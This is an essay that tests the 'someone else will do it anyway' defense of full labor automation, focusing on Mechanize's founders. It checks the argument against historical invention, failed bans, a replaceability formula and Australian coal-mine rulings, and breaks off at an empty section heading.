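# "Someone else will do it anyway": the argument in the race to automate work, tested against past pauses in geoengineering and genetic engineering

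## What the argument says and who makes it

People who build a risky technology often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, others would carry on and the outcome would be much the same. People in artificial intelligence now use this old defense for an unusually large project, which is to replace human labor with machines across the entire economy.

In October 2025, the founders of a company devoted to that project made the case at length in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They say AI developers face a false choice between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help people do the jobs they have. Agents will be so much more useful than tools, they argue, that somebody is bound to create them. In their view, a developer can decide only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

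Barnett and his co-authors think this holds for technology in general. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor, rather than to the more popular image of a ship's captain free to pick a destination. Their evidence is historical, mostly inventions that several people came up with separately at about the same time and bans that failed.

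"Full automation of work" here means machines able to do every paid job without a human worker. People also use "automation" for almost any labor-saving device, and the essay illustrates the difference with a dirty room. A vacuum is a tool that helps a cleaner, but the room still needs the cleaner. A robot that cleans on its own is a small piece of full automation, because a factory can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms without any human workers.

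### The company

All three authors, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 to measure how capable AI models are and study where the field is heading. In April 2025 the three announced a startup called Mechanize. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times profile, contrasts them with the executives of earlier years, who assured reporters that their products would only assist workers. The Mechanize founders said openly that they expected to automate most white-collar jobs eventually.

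The company's product is much narrower than that. Mechanize builds training environments and sells them to the leading AI labs, but it trains no models itself. An environment is a simulated piece of work. A model receives some software and an assignment, such as adding a feature or tracking down a bug, and an automatic grader scores the result. In reinforcement learning, the training method that uses these environments, the score acts as a reward, so over many attempts the model gets better at whatever scores well. In its guide for job applicants, Mechanize compares each task to a take-home test for a coding agent. One engineer typically spends a week on a task, and most of that week goes into making the grader fair and reliable. A task is worth selling only if the best current models fail at it because they lack some important ability, so the engineers have to look for what models still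 cannot do. Mechanize is starting with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to cover all valuable work in the economy.

People who worry about AI criticized the launch. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Others asked whether Epoch's research had been contributing to AI development all along. According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, one of Epoch's directors remarked sarcastically that a "comms crisis" was just the right birthday present. The critics assumed that the three researchers' career choices matter, which the researchers came close to denying in an essay they published six months later.

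### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument that any single builder could use, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The technology will come.
2. If I stand aside, another will do it about as soon.
3. So my doing it changes nothing.
4. So I may do it.

Barnett and colleagues never set out the argument in these steps or say explicitly that inevitability gives them permission. But they start with a forecast, claim that the only choice left is to hasten automation or wait for it, and close by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. Getting from the forecast to the job advertisement takes further premises, and steps 2 to 4 are the obvious candidates.

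Step 1, the inevitability premise, is that somebody will develop the technology, whatever any one person, company or country decides. It leaves open who will do so and when, so step 2 does not follow from it. Similarly, we can be sure that climbers will eventually reach every summit in a mountain range without being sure that anyone will reach a particular one this year if the only party now climbing it turns back.

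Step 2 is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if I did not. This depends a lot on who "I" is. If an engineer turns down a job at Mechanize, the next applicant will probably take it. If the whole company closed, its customers would have to find other suppliers or write their own tasks, which might take a while. If a country with several of the leading labs stopped, it would leave a far bigger gap. It is easy to show that step 2 holds for the engineer and then assume, without saying so, that it holds for the company or the country.

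Mechanize's own recent history is odd evidence on this point. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) described talks for Google to hire some of the company's staff and take a non-exclusive license to its technology, in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million earlier that year. Google then completed the hiring deal, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him at Google DeepMind from August 2026, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize.

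Companies do not usually discuss sums like that for something they could get from another firm next month. But the figure covered license fees, salaries and payments to investors, and Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic at coding. In a race, where each party speeds up because it expects the others to do so, a few months' advantage can be worth a great deal of money to one racer even if the field as a whole would hardly have slowed without it. The price is therefore decent evidence that these people were hard for Google to replace quickly, but much weaker evidence that full automation would have come later without them.

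Step 3 is a claim about what would have happened if the actor had chosen differently. "Changes nothing" is literally true only if the replacement would do the same thing at the same time and in the same way. "About as soon" already weakens that claim by allowing a little delay, and how much it weakens the claim depends on how much a delay of a month or a year matters.

Step 4 depends on a moral principle that the list leaves out, roughly that an act is permissible if the outcome would have been the same without it. Steps 1 to 3 could all be true even if this principle is false. The replacement excuse is the whole pattern of justifying an act by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will."

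### Three versions that people run together

The four steps spell out one version of the defense, which might be called "it makes no difference." Speakers also use the slogan "someone else will do it anyway" for two other versions, and they often switch from one version to another within a paragraph.

"It makes no difference" is only a reason why nobody should complain about the work, not a reason to do it. The same argument could equally be used to excuse work on a technology that everybody agreed was dreadful.

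In the "better us than someone worse" version of the argument, somebody will build the technology anyway, but the outcome depends on who builds it, so a careful builder has a reason, maybe a duty, to build it before a careless one does. Leaders of large AI companies tend to make this version of the argument.

The argument "It is good, so sooner is better" does not depend on whether anyone else is working on the technology. If the technology will do people a great deal of good, bringing it forward by a year gives them another year of that good.

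The three versions of the argument depend on different facts. If every other developer in the world gave up tomorrow, "it makes no difference" would fail because the last developer's choice would decide the outcome, and "better us than someone worse" would fail because there would be no one worse left to beat. "Sooner is better" would be unaffected. If instead the rivals were all still at work but full automation would leave most people worse off, "sooner is better" would fail and the other two would be unaffected. A person who retreats from one version to another under questioning is therefore making a different argument, and usually has something new to prove.

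Mechanize relies on "it makes no difference" and "sooner is better." The essay makes the first argument when it claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now." It makes the second in its last part, which holds that full automation is desirable and that people should speed it up. Mechanize does not argue "better us than someone worse" or present itself as more careful than its competitors. It would find it hard to do so convincingly, since a firm that supplies the leading labs as a group has little say over which of them gets ahead.

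The two versions they do use contradict each other. Mechanize's work cannot both change nothing and hasten full automation, because hastening it changes the date. Barnett and colleagues can fairly reply that they only ever called the destination fixed, since they say outright that barriers cause delay and that delaying or regulating the use of a technology may be possible. But if the date can be influenced, step 3 is false as it stands, and the replacement excuse no longer applies to what the company proposes to do, which is to bring the date forward. Whether that is a service or a harm depends on whether full automation is good.

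They seem to see this. They grant that a reader could accept that full automation is inevitable and still want to delay it to keep human labor relevant for as long as possible, but they answer that the benefits will probably far outweigh the drawbacks. The essay's moral case therefore rests mostly on the claim that "sooner is better", which gets two paragraphs. The benefits they list are vast material abundance, medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, an unprecedented burst of invention, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. The point about cures is the strongest. If it is right, people will die because of delay, and anyone who favors delay ought to explain what justifies those deaths.

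The essay has no such list of costs. It does not explain who would own the machines or what people without wages would live on. Besiroglu had touched on this at the launch, when the company was describing its market as the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Dyos reported him as saying that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot fill. That may well be true of partial automation, but full automation would leave no such roles. His fallback was that people also get income from rents, dividends and government welfare. They do, but very unevenly, and welfare depends on what governments decide. According to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, when a reporter asked Barnett whether automating all labor was ethical, he appealed to how rich society as a whole would become, but many people's share of that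 wealth could shrink even if the total grew enormously.

"Sooner is better" also assumes that automation would go as well if it came early as if it came late, and the essay doesn't argue for this. If laws, safety methods or income support need time to catch up, slower automation could leave people better off once it arrives, even after counting the cures that were delayed.

### Why geoengineering and genetic engineering are useful tests

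The inevitability premise is a claim about what happens when people try to hold a technology back, so it can be checked against cases where they tried. A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed or imposed halt meant to last until a certain date or until some condition is met, whereas a ban has no such end point. In a de facto moratorium, no law forbids the activity, but it stops because the bodies that would have to approve, fund or permit it decline to.

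An abandoned technology that no one wanted is a poor test of the argument. Barnett and colleagues also set aside nuclear power, which many countries restricted, because they say coal, gas and other substitutes did the same job for nearly the same price. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample," but discount it because, they argue, cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about one generation. Their firm prediction covers technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

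This is a reasonable way to sharpen the claim, but it makes it harder to refute, because a defender can nearly always say afterwards that the advantages of a restrained technology were not quick or overwhelming enough. The remedy is to ask in each case what people at the time expected to gain, how soon, and whether they could have got it another way.

Geoengineering and genetic engineering both meet that standard fairly well. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. Its supporters expect it to work within a few years, far faster than cuts in emissions can. Genetic engineering covers several technologies with separate histories. Recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, seemed likely to lead to new medicines and a new industry. Engineered crops seemed likely to produce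 larger harvests. Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants, raised the possibility of permanently removing some inherited diseases from a family.

People have partly held back both geoengineering and genetic engineering. Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a scale that would cool the planet, but a few groups have tried small releases. Biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, then resumed them under safety rules. Such partial restraint is informative because it can test the argument's two claims separately: that the technology will come eventually, and that holding back changes nothing. A pause that ends after some years is consistent with the first claim, but it contradicts the second if the work resumed later than it otherwise would have, or under rules that would not otherwise have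 existed.

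## Whether full automation of work is bound to happen

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by a logic of its own and shapes societies more than they shape it. Most scholars use the term as an accusation, so few people apply it to themselves. Barnett and colleagues hold an unusually strong version of the view, in which humanity will arrive at roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now decides. Most of their evidence comes from the history of invention, not from AI. They bring in automation near the end as one more case of a general rule, so their argument about automation depends heavily on that rule.

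### Inventions that people made twice

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to make aluminum by passing a current through aluminum oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a mineral. Smelters still use the process. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany built jet engines independently in the late 1930s. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design the same day.

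Barnett and his co-authors take such coincidences as a sign that inventions appear almost spontaneously once the groundwork is there. They rely on the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is normal in science and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. Merton hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples," in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes at more length.

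Multiple invention seems to be common beyond the famous examples. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had pursued the same thing. For 105 he found at least a workable description or a serious attempt by somebody else, and for 72 he found a parallel success or near-success. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

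But the list of repeated inventions includes only things that somebody made. A device that was feasible in 1850 but that nobody ever built can't appear on it. The count therefore measures how often the things people invent are invented more than once, while the inevitability premise depends on how often people invent what they could invent. Suppose humanity had built only a tenth of the technologies within its reach, and each had three separate inventors. The historical record would seem to support determinism strongly, even though nine tenths of the possible technologies would be missing from it.

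Independent discovery is also much less common outside the famous cases. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it in ordinary research. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implied that someone else would reach the result first on about 2.5 percent of projects. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein models in a shared database before publishing, more than one team had independently worked out the structure for 2.9 percent of proteins. Even a generous count puts simultaneous inventions at about 0.02 percent of American patents.

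Clancy then turns these figures into a rough answer to the question of what would have happened if a discoverer had given up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 to 3 percent a year and stays there, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years lies between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, which is 54 to 67 percent. Most ordinary findings would still be missing two decades later. But important problems attract more people. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, which Clancy tries out for an important idea, the chance of a twenty-year gap drops to 12 percent. He concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust and the branches and twigs are not. (The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, and he admits that it might go either way.)

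Full automation surely belongs to the trunk, since its value is obvious in advance and many people are working toward it. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the loss of any one inventor would be unlikely to prevent it. But to show that it is bound to happen, they need evidence that it would happen even if many people held back on purpose. Multiple discovery can't provide that evidence, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell and Gray.

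### A fixed order

Barnett and his co-authors take their other historical evidence from societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and his co-authors infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses evolved similar eyes.

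The likeness is real, but they chose the items on the list, and some are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes the concept of zero, which the Spanish did not work out for themselves; it reached Europe from India through the Arab world. They also cite the wheel as an independent invention. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but had no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. It was also Cortés who crossed the ocean, which shows that two societies can develop along the same path and still be many centuries apart. That gap matters to anyone who wants to know whether a technology will arrive in their lifetime.

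The economist Heilbroner made a more careful argument for a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), an article that renewed the debate about determinism, according to Smith in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Heilbroner argued that the steam mill followed the hand mill because it was the next stage on a single line of advance, and that no society could reach nuclear power before it had mastered electricity. He pointed to simultaneous discovery, the absence of sudden leaps (nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700) and scientists' ability, in many cases, to say in general terms what will be possible in twenty-five or even fifty years.

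He thought two constraints make technologies develop in a particular order. People can't apply knowledge they don't yet have or build what their industries can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but as an expensive toy. A useful one required large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting the piston to fit. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator also failed because the industries around it were not ready.

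All this supports the claim that some steps must come before others, but it doesn't follow that the earlier steps lead to the later ones. Builders can't add the third floor of a house before the second, but many houses have only two floors.

Heilbroner offered a plausible case for determinism rather than a proof, and he limited it to societies interested in developing technology. He also allowed that rewards and policy help decide where technology advances. For example, manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to take hold in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labor was expensive. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular era, in which markets and science had freed technical change while "the agencies for the control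 or guidance of technology are still rudimentary." On this view, technology seems beyond human control partly because people haven't yet built the institutions to steer it.

### Competition as the driving force

A fixed order does little to explain what keeps societies moving along it. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and by 2025 was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, attributes this movement to competition. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." Many groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

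The proposal also explains why historians of technology disagree so much. Those who study an invention closely find people arguing, changing their minds and going down dead ends, and conclude that it could have gone differently. Those who look at centuries find steady trends. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon while colleagues study how wind and thrown stones make waves. The colleagues are right about wind and stones, but they would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's influence just because nobody has yet explained how it pulls on water.

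Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the skill was lost. Many historians would not go that far, but Japan certainly fell far behind the West in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

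Japan is good evidence that a society's restraint can collapse when a stronger rival arrives, but its restraint also lasted for around two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan managed this only because it was an island, and that a country on the open steppe would have had far less freedom to hold back. That seems right. The pressure comes from rivals who have not held back and who are close enough, or strong enough, to put others at a disadvantage for holding back. It would ease if the rivals held back too. Dafoe observes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that a more global culture can change how this kind of selection works.

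Competition gives Barnett and colleagues a much better argument than the example of Hall and Héroult does, but it makes their forecast conditional. They expect a country that turns AI down to soon fall behind all the others. This assumes the other countries carry on, so the forecast doesn't cover a case where the leading powers all abstain together, which would be very hard to arrange.

### Controls that failed, and restraint that nobody remembers

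If competition is that strong, attempts to control a valuable technology should fail, and Barnett and his co-authors give three examples of such failures. Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for the government. Those efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

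In each case the technology already existed, and the authorities wanted to keep using it. The monarchs had uses for printing, Britain ran its factories on the machines, and the American government relied on encryption. They were trying to keep other people from having the technology, or from using it in ways they disliked. These cases are a fair warning to anyone who hopes to contain a finished AI system, since a trained model is about as easy to copy as encryption software. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can refrain from building something, especially something that requires enormous data centers rather than a printing shop.

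Nuclear weapons are a tougher test than nuclear power, which is why Barnett and his co-authors prefer that example. Nothing else did what the bomb did, and many countries built it despite efforts to limit its spread. Yet governments have started or considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a bomb. Some of those governments could rely on an ally's weapons, which partly substituted for having their own. The case supports the claim that somebody will build such a technology, but it counts against the claim that everybody who could build it will be forced to.

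A list of remembered cases will also nearly always overstate how often restraint fails, because people remember technologies that were built despite a ban and tend to forget those that were considered and dropped, which leave at most a few papers in an archive. Hardly anyone has heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, because nobody built it. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume, sometimes correctly, that it was never practical and that its backers would have raced ahead if it had been. Nobody can say how large the overestimate is, since many of the relevant cases went unrecorded.

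### Why developers might not stop at tools

None of this history bears directly on the choice between tools that help workers and machines that replace them. On that question, Barnett and his co-authors rely on their example of the dirty room, where human labor remains the bottleneck however good the vacuum is. Ten cleaners with equipment that makes them five times as fast do the work of fifty. To do the work of a thousand, their employer has to find another 190 people, while an employer with robots can order more robots.

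This is a strong argument about incentives, and it could be strengthened by adding that developers have no obvious place to stop. A coding tool that finishes most of a task becomes more useful if it finishes a little more, so the improved version sells, and so does the one after it. An industry could reach full automation through a long series of such improvements without anyone deciding to. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect AI to assist workers in the short run, simply because its abilities are still limited.

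The argument is weaker when applied to full automation. It starts from the premise that a machine could in principle perform any task, but the machine may still cost more than a person. Customers sometimes want a human nurse or musician, and a law can require that a person be responsible for a decision. Some people could therefore still be paid to work even if machines could do every job. Competitive pressure to automate is strongest where keeping a human is expensive. It would be much weaker for the last few jobs, because a country or company would lose little by keeping them for people.

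This may not be much comfort. Rodriguez and Cox introduced a July 2026 podcast episode about a plan to slow AI down. Under that plan, economic output would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. That would fall short of full automation, but most people who had lost their wages would hardly notice the difference.

### Eventually, soon, and in this form

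Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable." No finite pause could prove them wrong, because a ban that collapses after five years counts as support and one that holds for fifty can still be called a delay. Their reply on human cloning, that it is too soon to tell, protects the claim in the same way. The claim may still be true. But it seems certain because it combines three forecasts that need separate evidence: that full automation will come eventually, that it will come soon, and that it will come in the form its builders now have in mind.

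The claim that full automation will happen eventually is the easiest version to believe. If civilization lasts for many centuries and keeps getting better at building machines, it would be surprising if machines never became able to do all paid work. But even this forecast is conditional. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he and his superiors had believed the computer, there might have been no advanced economy left to automate. The incident shows that a long-run forecast about technology depends on a good deal of luck, though it doesn't show that survivors would have chosen different inventions.

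Technologies often don't emerge soon after they become possible, though Barnett and his co-authors say they routinely do. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, suspects that such waits are common.

The case that a technology arrives soon after it becomes possible is stronger for AI than for most technologies. From Nvidia's revenue, Barnett and his co-authors infer that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Dafoe similarly notes that people had the ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to exploit them. He adds that once computing gets cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment with it,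 so a breakthrough is unlikely to come much later than it could. This is probably the best reason to think that AI would be hard to delay for long. But computing power gets cheaper because companies spend vast sums on chips and factories, and they could spend less. The two-year lag also comes from a period when hardly anyone in the field was trying to slow down.

History suggests that one invention can have very different effects in different places. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed much less there, partly because Chinese requires thousands of characters while a European alphabet needs a few dozen. A determinist can fairly answer that the idea came back anyway and that computers now set Chinese type with ease. The world did converge on cheap printing, but several centuries of Chinese and European history went differently in the meantime.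 Clancy's general reason to expect such convergence is that useful technologies could be few, even if the range of possible ones is huge, and inventors can find them by many routes.

One can therefore consistently accept that automation is coming and deny that people have lost control over what it does to them. Who owns the machines, how fast companies adopt them, and whether displaced workers share in the gains all depend on law and political power. Someone who holds this view could agree with almost all of Barnett and his co-authors' history and still reject their conclusion that the only choice left is whether to hurry.

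Keller Scholl, who calls himself a determinist, reaches a similar position in *Water Above the Ocean*. He thinks the way a society produces things strongly shapes what kind of society it is. Farming rice, for instance, takes shared irrigation and coordination between neighbors, whereas a family can grow wheat by itself. This is why full automation worries him. Governments have had to treat their citizens fairly well because they needed the citizens' labor. Without that need, people would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers, or on the power of a population that no longer does valuable work, and he thinks neither is reliable.

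Scholl also objects to the image of the stream. Water does run downhill, but much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. He thinks independence from Britain was bound to come to Canada, Australia and India, but Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Someone who knew only that independence was coming could not have predicted how it would happen in each country.

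He expects self-driving cars to save millions of lives and counts the deaths from delaying them as a real harm. He also does not want the United States to stop AI progress on its own. But going faster leaves a society less time to adapt and prepare, which he thinks raises every risk of the transition. He writes that this might be worth it, but that people who choose to speed things up should argue for it openly and "not pretend that we are innocent agents of gravity."

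## What changes when one actor stands aside

How much a developer changes by quitting depends on the degree to which others would replace it. People who say "someone else will do it anyway" tend to assume that either another developer is waiting to step in or nobody is. A short formula can represent the degrees in between.

Say an actor is deciding whether to do something harmful. H is the harm if the actor goes ahead, and r is the chance that somebody else does the same thing if the actor doesn't. The other party may start later, so d is the delay in years and h is the harm that each year of delay avoids. The other party may also do the work more or less dangerously, so H′ is the harm if they do it. On average, standing aside averts this much harm:

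(1 − r)H + r[d·h − (H′ − H)]

The first term covers the chance that nobody steps in, in which case none of the harm happens. The second covers the chance that somebody does. Standing aside then only delays the harm, and the actor has to subtract any extra harm the replacement causes from the benefit of that delay.

Suppose H is 100 in some unit, the chance of a replacement is 90 percent, the replacement takes half a year longer, and each year of delay avoids 4 units of harm. If the replacement is exactly as harmful as the original, standing aside averts 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2, which is 11.8. If the replacement is 15 percent more harmful, the sum becomes 10 + 0.9 × (2 − 15), which is −1.7, so standing aside makes things slightly worse. Other values of r give very different answers, with d and h unchanged:

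| Chance of replacement (r) | Harm averted if H′ = 100 | Harm averted if H′ = 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | −11.9 |

At r = 0.9, standing aside backfires only if the replacement is at least about 13 percent more harmful. That threshold falls to 3 percent at r = 0.99, while at r = 0.5 the replacement would have to be more than twice as harmful.

In the formula, "my doing it changes nothing" means that r is 1, d is 0 and H′ equals H, unless the terms cancel out. Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation is good, would put minus signs in front of H and h, and the formula would give the benefit lost when a developer quits. That benefit shrinks in the same way as the harm. A developer who thinks replaceability removes nine tenths of the blame should also claim only a tenth of the credit.

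### An engineer, a company and a country

For an engineer, H is a small share of whatever the employer does, r is usually high, and d is the few weeks or months that hiring takes. The rest of the team keeps working in the meantime, so the field may lose only hours. H′ could be smaller or larger than H. A less able replacement might make slower progress, which is good if the work is harmful, or might make more dangerous mistakes.

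For a company, r depends on whether competitors or customers could make the same product, and d on how long they would need. A firm six months ahead of its nearest rival might delay the product by about six months if it closed, or by much less if all its staff joined the rival. H′ depends on how careful the rival is, so companies that claim to be the more responsible developer are making a claim about H′.

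Few countries have the chips, money and engineers to take over from a leading one, so r is lower for a country than for an engineer, and the delay, d, could last years. The value of each year of delay, h, therefore matters much more. It is also harder to treat r as fixed. If a leading country stopped, others might slow down because they had less to fear, or speed up because they saw a chance to get ahead.

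A group's r can't be inferred from the r of its members. Each of a thousand engineers might be 99 percent replaceable if the other 999 stay, but if all thousand quit in the same month, their employers would struggle to replace them.

### Partial replacement in markets

So far somebody either steps in or doesn't. In a market, other suppliers usually make up part of what one supplier withdraws, and buyers go without the rest. The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand measures how many percent less people buy when the price goes up by 1 percent, and the elasticity of supply measures how many percent more producers make. If e_d and e_s are the sizes of these two numbers, then for each unit that one supplier withdraws, total output falls by

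e_d / (e_s + e_d)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, a 1 percent rise in price reduces buying by 0.5 percent and increases production by 1 percent. If one producer withdraws 1 percent of the world's output, the price therefore has to rise by two thirds of a percent to end the shortage. The remaining producers replace two thirds of the withdrawn output, and total output falls by the other third.

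Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive this result for crude oil and identify the three cases in which total output does not fall. In the first, people buy the same amount whatever the price. In the second, other producers can expand without limit at the current price. In the third, the withdrawn unit would never have been produced, as with a well that costs more to run than its oil is worth. They consider the first two cases implausible for oil, because drivers can travel less or buy electric cars and because extra oil gets more expensive to extract.

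In their central estimates, keeping a barrel of oil off the market prevents 40 to 50 percent of the emissions it would have caused. They ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and kinds of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of them. The kind of oil matters because a replacement barrel can be cleaner or dirtier than the original. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions. Withdrawing it prevents about 280 kilograms if the replacement comes from other oil sands, and about 350 if it comes from a random mix of the world's fields, which are cleaner on average. This calculation uses the earlier formula without the delay, where r is the share of the barrel that others replace and H′ is the emissions of the replacement oil.

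A finished AI model is closer to unlimited supply than oil is. If one of several similar models disappeared, the owners of the others could serve most of its users at about the same price, provided they had enough chips. Developing a new model is different, because other companies can't quickly expand their engineering teams and computing power. A company is therefore likely to change more by withdrawing before it has built a model than by withdrawing the model after competitors have caught up.

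### "Another mine will supply the coal"

Mining companies have made the replacement argument in court, where they can be asked to prove it. Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, near a country town in New South Wales, and extract 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, most of it for making steel. The company's expert, Fisher, said that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that emissions might rise, because Australian mines operate to higher environmental standards. In terms of the formula, he was claiming that r was close to 1 and that H′ might be greater than H.

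Chief Judge Brian Preston rejected both claims in the New South Wales Land and Environment Court's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). He said nobody could be certain that new foreign mines would replace the coal. India, for example, had taxed coal and planned to expand renewable energy greatly, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. The amount of coal that foreign mines replaced would also depend on supply, demand and prices, and the company had given no evidence about those. Preston also objected that an unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable because some other mine might cause it instead, which would hold whatever the value of r.

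He relied partly on a 2017 American case, *WildEarth Guardians v. US Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had approved leases for expanding coal mines on the grounds that the country would burn the same amount of coal either way. The appeals court found nothing in the bureau's records to support this assumption of "perfect substitution" and called it irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. If the leased coal was cheaper than the alternatives, coal prices would rise without it and people would burn less.

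The coal experts on both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand for this kind of coal. Preston used that to show that mining was unlikely to move abroad and that the world's steelmakers did not need Rocky Hill. But it weakens his reasoning by making replacement within Australia look quite likely, and coal from another Australian mine would cause much the same emissions when burned. The ruling is a good reason not to assume that r is 1, but it did not establish that r was low. Preston did not need r to be low, because he held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, also attributes the refusal mainly to grounds other than emissions.

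The judgment still had influence. In September 2019 the state's planning commission refused the large Bylong coal mine on similar climate reasoning, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*. In 2022 Waratah Coal told the Queensland Land Court that its mine would not affect total emissions because its coal would displace lower-quality coal. The court answered that any coal the mine displaced would most likely be of similarly high rank, according to Mallesons' *Land Court refuses Queensland coal mine on environment and human rights grounds*.

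Other rulings have favoured the companies. In 2016, before the Rocky Hill case, Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that refusing the huge Alpha mine would not reduce global emissions, because power stations would get their coal elsewhere. In 2024 the Full Federal Court dismissed a challenge to decisions by Australia's environment minister, who had reasoned partly that other coal would replace the output of two proposed mine expansions. The judges had to decide only whether the minister had reasoned lawfully, not whether the prediction was right.

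One of those two expansions, at the Mount Pleasant mine, reached the High Court of Australia on a different question. Drugmand (2026), in *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, reported that the judges ruled three to two in October that the state's approval was invalid, because the planning commission had failed to consider conditions for minimizing emissions from burning the coal, which made up 98 percent of the project's total. Crosby (2026), in *The High Court coal win that may close the door it opened*, argues that a political backlash could exclude such emissions from planning decisions altogether. Preston had hoped that one refusal would encourage others, but if Crosby is right, blocking one mine could make the next one easier to approve.

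### Replaceability in career choice

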